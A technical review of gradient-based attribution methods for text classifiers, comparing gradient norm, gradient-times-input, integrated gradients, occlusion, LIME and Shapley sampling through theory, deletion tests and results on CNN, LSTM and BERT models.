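# Which gradient attribution method is most faithful for text models? The comparative studies

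## The methods compared and the meaning of faithfulness

Gradient attribution methods explain a neural network's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. They compute the scores from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. For text, each word or piece of a word gets a score, which software usually shows as a coloured highlight. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled a film review negative can look for the words with the strongest colour. Different methods often highlight different words for the same prediction, so researchers have run many experiments to find out which method best reflects what the model used.

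*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the methods can disagree about a single sentence. The sentence is from SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the model is BERT, a widely used transformer. The norm (overall size) of the gradient ranks the word "eastwood" highest in the sentence. Gradient-times-input ranks it lowest, as does LIME, a method that uses no gradients. Integrated gradients (IG) ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model associates particular names with one label could not tell from these four rankings whether the suspicion is right.

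### One score per token

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Gradient methods work on embeddings because a gradient can only be computed for an input that can change by a tiny amount. *Propagation-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) points out that small changes are meaningless for discrete inputs. Tokens are discrete, so there is no token a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad", but the embedding of "good" can be moved that far towards the embedding of "bad".

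Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the embeddings of a text with $n$ tokens and $f_c(x)$ for the model's output for class $c$. The gradient with respect to token $i$,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i},$$

is itself a vector, with one number for each dimension of the embedding. In the standard smaller BERT that makes 768 numbers per token. A highlight needs a single number, so the researcher has to pick a rule for combining them, which the literature calls aggregation.

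The choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, and token A had the gradient (3, −3) while token B had (1, 1). The plain mean gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, because A's two large values cancel. The L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, gives 6 and 2, and the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, gives about 4.2 and 1.4, so both norms rank A first. Published work has used all three rules, often under the same name, "gradient" or "saliency", so two papers that appear to test the same method may be testing different ones.

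### The formulas and their cost

The gradient norm is the simplest score:

$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}^2} \quad\text{or}\quad s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_1 = \textstyle\sum_j |g_{ij}|.$$

The gradient norm measures how sharply the output responds to a very small change in the embedding. Covert and Lee stress that this sensitivity is not necessarily related to the effect of removing the token. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the idea from image recognition and applied it to recurrent sentiment models, including LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. They plotted the absolute gradient for each embedding dimension separately. Averaging these absolute values gives the L1 norm divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the L1 norm.

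Gradient-times-input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

Its use on text grew out of a June 2014 paper, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, in which Denil, Demiraj and colleagues used gradients to pick out important words and sentences in film reviews. In December 2014, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas spelled out the derivation for words in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They treated each word as a switch, set to 1 for the word that is present and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The model first multiplies each word's embedding by its switch, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to the switch is the dot product above. They then took its absolute value, whereas most later users keep the sign.

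A second derivation leads to the same formula. If we replace the model with its tangent at the input, setting the embedding of token $i$ to the zero vector lowers the output by $g_i \cdot x_i$. Gradient-times-input thus takes little computation and estimates the effect of removing the token. The estimate is good where the model is close to linear between the embedding and zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average. They derived it from two axioms, and it also addresses saturation, the tendency of gradients to shrink towards zero once a model is confident. The method needs a baseline $b$, an input that stands for missing information, and it collects gradients at $m$ points on the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

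$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right).$$

With a zero baseline and $m = 1$, the formula reduces to gradient-times-input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the exact integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). Choosing a baseline is harder than choosing the number of steps. The usual suggestion for images is a black picture. For text, researchers have used zero vectors, the average embedding, and the embeddings of special tokens for padding, unknown words or masked positions.

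Occlusion skips the gradient and carries out the removal:

$$s_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ deleted or replaced by a neutral stand-in. It too has a precursor in image recognition, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to neural models of text.

Most comparisons include two further methods that do not use gradients. LIME masks many random subsets of the tokens, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the token scores. Shapley sampling adds tokens back in random orders and scores each token by the average change in the output when it is added.

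The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes the gradient for all tokens at once.

| Method | Sign | Passes for $n$ tokens | Example with 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | unsigned | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input | signed | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| IG with $m$ steps | signed | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | 200 at 100 steps |
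| Occlusion | signed | $n + 1$ forward | 26 |
| LIME with $s$ masked copies | signed | $s$ forward | 1,000 at 1,000 copies |
| Shapley sampling with $s$ orders | signed | about $s \times n$ forward | 2,500 at 100 orders |

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gap in computation widens as texts get longer. On BERT, occlusion needed about 12 times the computation of the plain gradient for sentence pairs averaging 27 tokens, and about 120 times for film reviews averaging 835 tokens (of which the BERT model could process at most 512). Shapley sampling needed roughly 330 times the computation of the plain gradient for the sentence pairs and 4,500 times for the reviews. The paper's absolute operation counts are far too small for a model with 110 million parameters, so only the ratios are worth using.

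The output $f_c$ can be either the probability of the class or the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In a two-class model that uses a sigmoid function $\sigma$ for this conversion, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $\sigma'$ evaluated at the logit. This factor is positive and the same for every token, so gradient norm and gradient-times-input rank the tokens the same way with either output. IG's ranking can change because it uses gradients at many points, each with its own factor. Bastings and colleagues tried both versions and saw an appreciable difference only for IG.

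### Signed and unsigned scores

A signed score shows whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. If a model classifies "the plot is thin but the cast is wonderful" as positive, deleting "thin" should raise the positive output, and occlusion then gives "thin" a negative score. The gradient norm measures only how sensitive the output is to "thin", not whether the word raises or lowers it.

The last token in an unsigned ranking is the one that mattered least, but in a signed ranking it may be the strongest evidence against the predicted class, while the tokens that mattered least score near zero and fall somewhere in the middle. This difference could explain some of the disagreement over "eastwood", since a word that weighs heavily against the verdict may well rank first by gradient norm and last by gradient-times-input. It would not explain IG's middling score.

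This ambiguity affects experiments that delete the top-ranked tokens. The top tokens in a signed ranking support the class, so deleting them should lower the output. A gradient-norm ranking can also place tokens that count against the class near the top, and deleting those raises the output again. Ranking signed scores by absolute value removes this difference between the methods but discards the signs. Some researchers have rejected the gradient norm because it is unsigned, although it was the best method on BERT in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, which tested only whether a method found the important tokens.

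### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and later comparisons rely on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they think the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, sees sensible reasons highlighted, and trusts reasoning that the model did not use.

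Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by how closely a method's highlights match the words people mark as important. People cannot judge whether an explanation fits the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the reasoning they would not need the explanation. Annotators mark the evidence that a person would use. If a sentiment model relied on a stray punctuation mark, a faithful explanation would highlight that mark, and annotators would count it as an error. Wrong predictions raise the same problem. They need explaining as much as right ones, but the evidence people mark points to a different answer.

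Measuring whether explanations help people at a task does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though the highlights were random.

Li and colleagues found an early case of a doubtful gradient map. Their plain recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients were large on the second clause and close to zero on "I hate the movie". When the researchers fed in the second clause alone, the network confidently classified it as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause to classify the full sentence as negative. They concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation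 and may fail where the model is highly non-linear.

No attribution method is likely to be faithful in every case. An attribution compresses the model's computation and so loses information, which means counterexamples can always be found. Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The comparative studies mostly do this, comparing how faithful the methods are relative to one another in particular settings.

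### Deletion tests

The most common measure of faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes or masks tokens in order of their scores and records how the output changes. If the highest-scoring tokens mattered most, removing them should change the output a lot. Atanasova and colleagues masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting from the highest score, and reported the area under the resulting performance curve. A lower area means that performance dropped sooner, so the method is rated more faithful.

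DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned the idea into two numbers that many later papers use. Let $r$ be the top-scored tokens, $x \setminus r$ the input without them, and $p$ the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model lost confidence without the top-ranked tokens, and low sufficiency, meaning those tokens alone were nearly enough to maintain its confidence. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one cut-off.

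A model might give "the film is dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. One method scores "dull" highest. The probability is 0.40 without "dull" and 0.85 with "dull" alone, so comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. Another method scores "film" highest. The probability is 0.88 without "film" and 0.55 with "film" alone, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.35. The first method is more faithful on both measures, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

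Suppose the sentence is "the film is dull and tedious". Deleting "dull" may barely change the output, because "tedious" is enough for a negative prediction. A method that correctly ranked "dull" first would then get no credit until both words were deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg classify deletion tests under what they call the linearity assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently, without endorsing it. The output may also fall because a half-deleted sentence is unlike anything in ordinary training data. Deletion tests can also favor occlusion, which computes its scores by deleting tokens. If a test removes just one token, in the same way as occlusion did, no method can lower the output more than occlusion.

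The test's results also depend heavily on how the values for each embedding dimension are combined. Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They multiplied gradient and embedding dimension by dimension, then combined the products in two ways. The mean gave an area of 57.0, slightly worse than the 56.1 of random scores, while the L2 norm gave 37.1, the best result for that model and dataset. The mean of the products is the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens exactly as gradient-times-input does. The L2 norm gives a variant of gradient-times-input that discards the sign. For the plain gradient, the mean and the norm tied at 38.0. This is odd because positive and negative numbers easily cancel in a mean, and Bastings and colleagues found the mean far worse than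 either norm on BERT. Taking absolute values before averaging would produce such a tie.

DeYoung and colleagues' results support the warning about human annotators. The study compared gradients with attention weights, the numbers a model uses to weight its tokens when it combines them. Attention agreed better with annotators on six of the seven datasets, but the gradient had higher comprehensiveness on all seven, which supports keeping agreement with people separate from faithfulness. On a set of commonsense questions, even random scores matched the annotators slightly better than the gradient did. However, attention did better than the gradient on sufficiency on five datasets, so two measures of faithfulness can disagree about which method is better.

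In 2014, Denil and colleagues ran a kind of sufficiency test that also failed to measure faithfulness, but for a different reason. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of sentences in each film review and passed them to a separate, simpler classifier. It reached 82.8% accuracy on these extracts, against 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on randomly chosen sentences. The extracts clearly held the information needed for the task, but the test didn't show whether the original network had used those sentences, because a different model classified them.

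Nobody can read a model's reasoning directly, so every study of the gradient methods uses something observable as a substitute. Mathematical analysis can show when two methods must agree. Many experimenters delete tokens from the inputs of trained classifiers. Some also retrain the model after each deletion, or train it on masked text from the start, so that inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. Bastings and colleagues, among others, add a feature to the data that the model has to use, then check which methods find it. Other studies test the methods on language models, where the output to explain is the next token.

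## What theory predicts about agreement between the methods

We can use algebra to work out in advance when some of these methods must agree. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An example is $f = 3a + b$ at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, where each letter is a token whose embedding is a single number. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it ranks $a$ first. Gradient-times-input gives 0.6 and 1, which puts $b$ first. Occlusion gives the same scores, because setting $a$ to zero lowers $f$ by 0.6 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 1. IG with a zero baseline also gives 0.6 and 1, because it multiplies each input by its average gradient, and the gradient here is the same at every point.

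Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that these three methods coincide on every linear model. They use an example to explain why the gradient can rank inputs differently. Two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a combined value in ten years of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient favors $x_2$ by about ten to one, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if an investor has already put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, $x_1$ contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contributions a global one. A gradient ranking can be right about sensitivity and still do badly in a deletion test, which measures contributions.

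The gap can be wider in text models. If a classifier's first step is to average the embeddings, every token has the same gradient. The gradient norm then gives every token the same score, while the other three methods can still score tokens differently.

Ancona and colleagues also show that occlusion is a gradient method in disguise. Replacing a token with zeros changes the output by the token's embedding times its average gradient, where the average runs over a path on which that token grows from zero and the others stay fixed. So the three signed methods differ only in where they measure the gradient:

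- Gradient-times-input measures it at the real input, which makes it IG with a single step.
- Occlusion averages it while one token grows from zero.
- IG averages it while all the tokens grow from zero together.

Where the gradient is taken matters only in a nonlinear model, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relation between gradient-times-input and IG for the internal components of language models, and warns that gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of actually changing a component.

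### Saturation

A model saturates when further evidence no longer raises its output. Take

$$f = \min(1,\, a + b) + 0.3c \quad\text{at}\quad a = b = c = 1.$$

As with "dull" and "tedious" earlier, either $a$ or $b$ is enough for the full effect, and the token $c$ adds a smaller effect. At this input $a + b = 2$, well past the point where the first term goes flat, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.3), and gradient-times-input is the same. Occlusion also gives (0, 0, 0.3), because removing only one of $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the output. IG starts from zero, and the first term rises for the first half of the path and is flat for the second half, so IG gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

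Which method scores best depends on how many tokens the test deletes, and on whether it deletes the top tokens or keeps them. IG does best when the test deletes the top two tokens, since deleting its top two lowers $f$ by 1.0, while deleting $c$ and either of the others lowers it by only 0.3.

| Test | Fall in $f$ with IG's order ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Fall in $f$ with the others' order ($c$, $a$, $b$) | Better order |
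|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top token | 0 | 0.3 | the others' |
| Delete the top two | 1.0 | 0.3 | IG's |
| Keep only the top token | 0.3 | 1.0 | IG's |
| Keep only the top two | 0.3 | 0 | the others' |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can therefore each favor either order on the same sentence, depending on the cut-off.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a single input and the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$, gradient-times-input gives 0, while IG and occlusion both give 1. Potts (2022) got the same values for gradient-times-input and IG by running the example in code for a Stanford course. Occlusion therefore detects the effect of a single word that saturates the model, but misses the effect of two words when either one is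 enough to saturate it. Gradient-times-input misses the effect in both cases.

IG's advantage depends on taking enough steps. With five steps in the three-token example, only two of the five points come before the bend, so $a$ and $b$ get 0.4 each and the scores add up to 1.1 instead of 1.3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this total and adding steps if it is wrong. For an LSTM translation system, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly non-linear.

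### Words that work together

A product can represent words that matter only in combination. Let $f = ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so that $f = 6$. Removing either token takes the output to zero, so occlusion scores both at 6. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so gradient-times-input also scores both at 6. Both methods count the interaction twice, so each method's scores add up to 12 for an output of 6. IG splits the interaction equally between the tokens and scores each at 3.

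Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe attribution methods in general by how they share out such effects. They separate the effect an input has by itself from the effects it has only together with others. Their example is an image classifier that scores a scene as a study room by the formula

$$3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}},$$

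where each variable is 1 if the object is present. Occlusion gives the book 5 points, its own 3 plus the whole interaction. The Shapley value gives it $3\tfrac{2}{3}$, because it divides the interaction equally among the three objects, and IG gives the same score in this case. The two can differ when one variable enters more strongly than another. For $f = a^2b$ at $a = b = 1$, IG gives $a$ two thirds of the output, and the Shapley value gives it half.

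Deng and colleagues count an attribution as faithful only if it distributes each interaction exactly once among the inputs involved. IG and the Shapley value meet this standard, but occlusion doesn't. The standard is reasonable for dividing up a total, but it isn't the only sensible one. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the lamp needs the full 2 points, which occlusion gives correctly.

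The double counting can change how the interacting tokens rank against another token. For $f = ab + 0.7c$ with all three tokens at 1, gradient-times-input and occlusion give (1, 1, 0.7), while IG gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) and ranks $c$ first. Deleting the top-ranked token lowers $f$ more under occlusion's order (1.0) than under IG's (0.7). Deleting the top two lowers it more under IG's order (1.7) than under occlusion's (1.0). The same reversal occurs in the saturated example, although the interaction there is of the opposite kind.

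Gradient-times-input and IG with a zero baseline must rank tokens identically if multiplying all the embeddings by a positive number $t$ multiplies the model's output by $t^k$, for some $k$ above zero. The gradient at the scaled input is then $t^{k-1}$ times the gradient at the real input. Averaging $t^{k-1}$ along the path gives $1/k$, so IG equals gradient-times-input divided by $k$. For $f = ab$, $k$ is 2. For a network built from ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) without added constants, $k$ is 1 and the two methods give identical scores.

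### Sensitivity-n and its results on text

Ancona and colleagues compared gradient-times-input, IG and occlusion with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which both pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer. LRP distributes the output itself, while DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the output and its value at a baseline input. The version of LRP they studied equals gradient-times-input if the network's only non-linear functions are ReLUs. It equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and its non-linear functions map zero to zero.

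They then defined a property that makes disagreement measurable. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set of $n$ inputs, the scores of the set add up to the change in output when the whole set goes to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i = f(x) - f(x_{S = 0}) \quad\text{for all } S \text{ with } |S| = n.$$

Occlusion satisfies this for $n = 1$ by construction. IG with a zero baseline satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model is linear. If two inputs interact, the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a single score per input can't match both the individual effects and the joint effect.

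Since no method can pass the test completely, they measured how close each one comes to passing. For each of about a thousand examples per dataset, they drew 100 random subsets of features of a given size, set those features to zero, and computed the correlation between the subsets' summed scores and the changes in output. The subsets ranged from one feature to about 80% of them. The text data were IMDB film reviews, cut at 500 words, with a vocabulary of 5,000. They trained an LSTM and a network with one hidden layer, and both reached 87.3% accuracy.

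The choice of method mattered for the LSTM but not for the shallow network, although the two classifiers had the same accuracy on the same reviews. On the shallow network, all five methods were equivalent and reached the maximum correlation at almost every subset size. Ancona and colleagues conclude that this network had become nearly linear, with each word contributing regardless of context. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT diverged from IG and did not give meaningful scores, because LSTM gates multiply signals together and DeepLIFT's rules don't handle products.

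In all their experiments, including those on images, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. In one example with a handwritten digit, deleting pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but IG's order overtook it after about 20 pixels. The small formulas above show the same reversal.

The text results are limited evidence about faithfulness. A random subset of a long review consists mostly of words that hardly matter, whereas users care about the few that matter most. The test also removes words by setting their embeddings to zero, the same baseline that occlusion and IG used to compute their scores. Ancona and colleagues left out the gradient norm because it has no sign, and they tested no transformers.

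### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural input. So they listed properties that any attribution ought to have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one place and the outputs differ, that place gets a non-zero score.
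- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently their builders wired them.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly says that completeness lets a reader treat each score as a share of the change in output.

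| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | no | no | yes |
| Gradient-times-input | only on some models, such as linear ones | no | yes |
| Occlusion | only on some models, such as linear ones | yes | yes |
| IG | yes | yes | yes |

Occlusion satisfies the sensitivity axiom even though it gave zero to both $a$ and $b$ in the saturated example, because the axiom covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one place. A sentence differs from an all-zero baseline at every word.

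The axioms alone don't single out IG. Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. If a method may average over several paths, the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms and can give different scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, IG gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

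A method can satisfy the axioms without being faithful. Completeness fixes only the total, so the scores (1.3, 0, 0) would also satisfy it in the saturated example. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a method satisfies completeness and a linearity condition, as IG does, its scores are in the worst case no better than random guessing for telling how a neural network responds to changes near the input. For example, suppose a function of one variable rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 1$, then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. With a zero baseline, IG at $x = 2$ gives a score of 1, even though raising $x$ a little lowers the output. The plain gradient is correctly negative there.

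The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, so it doesn't directly cover replacing a word with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used tabular data and images, not text. Still, the saturated example has a similar problem, because IG assigns 0.5 to $a$ even though deleting $a$ doesn't change the output.

Text adds a difficulty because the points between a word's embedding and the baseline usually don't match any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) argues that the model never learned to handle such points, so the gradients there may be misleading, and proposes a path whose intermediate points are real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) takes evenly spaced points on the straight line between the embedding and the baseline, then also moves to nearby words.

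*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) criticizes IG for moving every word towards the baseline at once. Its method moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The preferred baseline is the mask token, which stands in for missing words in the training of many language models. By Ancona and colleagues' identity, summing the result over a word's embedding dimensions gives exactly the occlusion score with the mask token as the replacement. This fix for IG's corrupted sentences therefore produces the same scores as occlusion but takes many times the computation. In the saturated example, it would again give (0, 0, 0.3).

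The choice of baseline can also change the ranking, even in a linear model. For $f = 3a + b$ at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, moving the baseline from zero to $a = b = 1$ changes IG's scores from (0.6, 1) to (−2.4, 0). Both pairs satisfy completeness. Ancona and colleagues call the zero baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary". Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a zero embedding is not a valid text input, but say it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Potts's baseline instead replaces the words with padding tokens and keeps the markers at the start and end of the text.

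### Attention and layer normalization

Transformers contain two operations that disrupt gradient-times-input in ways the small formulas only partly predict. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the problem by checking whether the total score stays the same from one layer to the next. This property, which they call conservation, is a layer-by-layer form of completeness.

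An attention head builds each output vector as a weighted average of its input vectors, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax, a function that turns matching scores $q_{ij}$ into positive weights adding up to 1. Since the matching scores themselves depend on the embeddings, a token affects the result both through what it contributes and through how much attention it attracts. Gradient-times-input counts both effects, much as it double-counts the product $ab$. With inputs and matching scores centred on zero, Ali and colleagues show that

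$$\text{total before the head} = \text{total after the head} + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance measures how closely the matching scores vary with the embeddings. It is unlikely to be zero, because the scores are computed from those embeddings. Its size differs between heads, so the explanation can give some heads too much weight and others too little.

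Layer normalization distorts the total of gradient-times-input more. It takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. Doubling all the numbers therefore leaves the result almost unchanged. The total measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow in proportion, so it is nearly zero. Ali and colleagues show that the layer multiplies the total by $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, which is about a hundred-thousandth when the variance is 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$.

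A standard transformer normalizes each token's vector separately, so each token's own gradient-times-input score vanishes when it is measured just before normalization. BERT normalizes every token's vector before the first attention layer, so gradient-times-input on the vectors entering that normalization is close to zero for every token, however important the token is. IG from an all-zero baseline can also be inaccurate there, because shrinking the vector changes nothing until it is almost zero, and evenly spaced steps can miss the change entirely. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring after the normalization.

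The gradient norm avoids this collapse. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient through layer normalization and finds that it loses its component along the centred input, the component that gradient-times-input depends on. Most of the gradient's length remains, but it is divided by the size of the input. The gradient norm can therefore still carry information, though it will tend to favor tokens with small vectors.

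Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalizing factor as constants while computing the gradient, then apply gradient-times-input as usual. They tested it on BERT-based classifiers by starting with a text of only unknown-word tokens and restoring the real tokens in order of score, highest first. A larger area under the curve of the correct class's probability indicates a better ranking.

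| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | .712 | .708 |
| Gradient-times-input | .847 | .920 |
| With the attention correction only | .855 | .911 |
| With the normalization correction only | .907 | .935 |
| With both corrections | .908 | .939 |

The normalization correction accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the attention correction alone made the IMDB result slightly worse. Both corrections together improved on plain gradient-times-input on all seven text datasets. But the uncorrected method was already far better than random and beat the last layer's attention weights on all seven, so a ranking can still be useful when the scores don't add up to the correct total. Ali and colleagues did not test IG, occlusion or the gradient norm.

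### Predictions that experiments can check

On shallow or nearly linear classifiers, gradient-times-input, zero-baseline IG and zero-occlusion should give almost the same rankings, though the gradient norm might give different ones. A large disagreement among the first three would suggest different baselines or a coding error.

In CNNs built from ReLUs and max-pooling, gradient-times-input should be close to zero-baseline IG when the output is the logit and the biases are small. Occlusion can differ from both. If two words activate the same filter with strengths 1 and 0.9, the two gradient methods give the stronger word a score of 1, while occlusion gives it 0.1 because removing it only lowers the maximum to 0.9.

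IG should score better relative to occlusion as a test deletes more tokens, and the change should be larger on long reviews that repeat their verdict than on short sentences. A test that replaces tokens with mask tokens should favor methods that use the mask token as their baseline.

Theory predicts that gradient-times-input does worse relative to the gradient norm on transformers, and later experiments found it weak on BERT and on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Layer normalization is the most likely cause. Experiments on LSTMs can test this, since the standard LSTM has no layer normalization. If gradient-times-input does just as badly on LSTMs, saturation or the multiplying gates would be a better explanation.

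## Deleting tokens from trained CNN, LSTM and BERT classifiers

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues published a deletion test of the same methods on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. We can use their results to check some of these predictions. They did not test IG, so checking the predictions about IG requires other experiments.

Their CNN slides filters over short runs of neighbouring words, applies a ReLU and keeps each filter's largest value. Their LSTM reads the text in both directions. Both start from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, while BERT had learned from a large body of text before the researchers trained it on each task. All three were ordinary classifiers in 2020, but transformers have since replaced CNNs and LSTMs for most text classification, so the results for those two are mainly of historical interest.

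The researchers trained each classifier five times from different random seeds on three datasets and averaged the results. The test sets contained 9,824 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 2,748 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, and 199 film reviews. The tweets average 21 tokens, slightly fewer than the sentence pairs.

The study's best-known conclusion, that gradient methods perform best, is based on five properties, and only one of them, faithfulness, is measured by deleting tokens. The others are agreement with the words that annotators marked, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, and two forms of consistency: whether models with similar internal activations get similar scores for the same text, and whether texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar scores. The overall average can therefore differ from the faithfulness result. For BERT on e-SNLI,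 LIME has the highest average but trails the gradient norm in the deletion test.

### The faithfulness scores

The scores are areas under the performance curve, so lower is better. They range from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 means performance averaged about 0.50 over the course of masking.

| Score | e-SNLI: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Tweets: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Reviews: BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
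| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 36.2 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean | 57.0 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 43.6 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 69.0 | 59.9 | 45.0 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 44.1 |
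| LIME | 48.1 | 56.2 | 51.9 | 42.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

Random scores gave 56.1 on e-SNLI, 56.5 on the tweets and 49.3 on the reviews. The Shapley sampling entry for BERT on e-SNLI matches the random one exactly, including the standard deviation, so one of the two may be a copying error.

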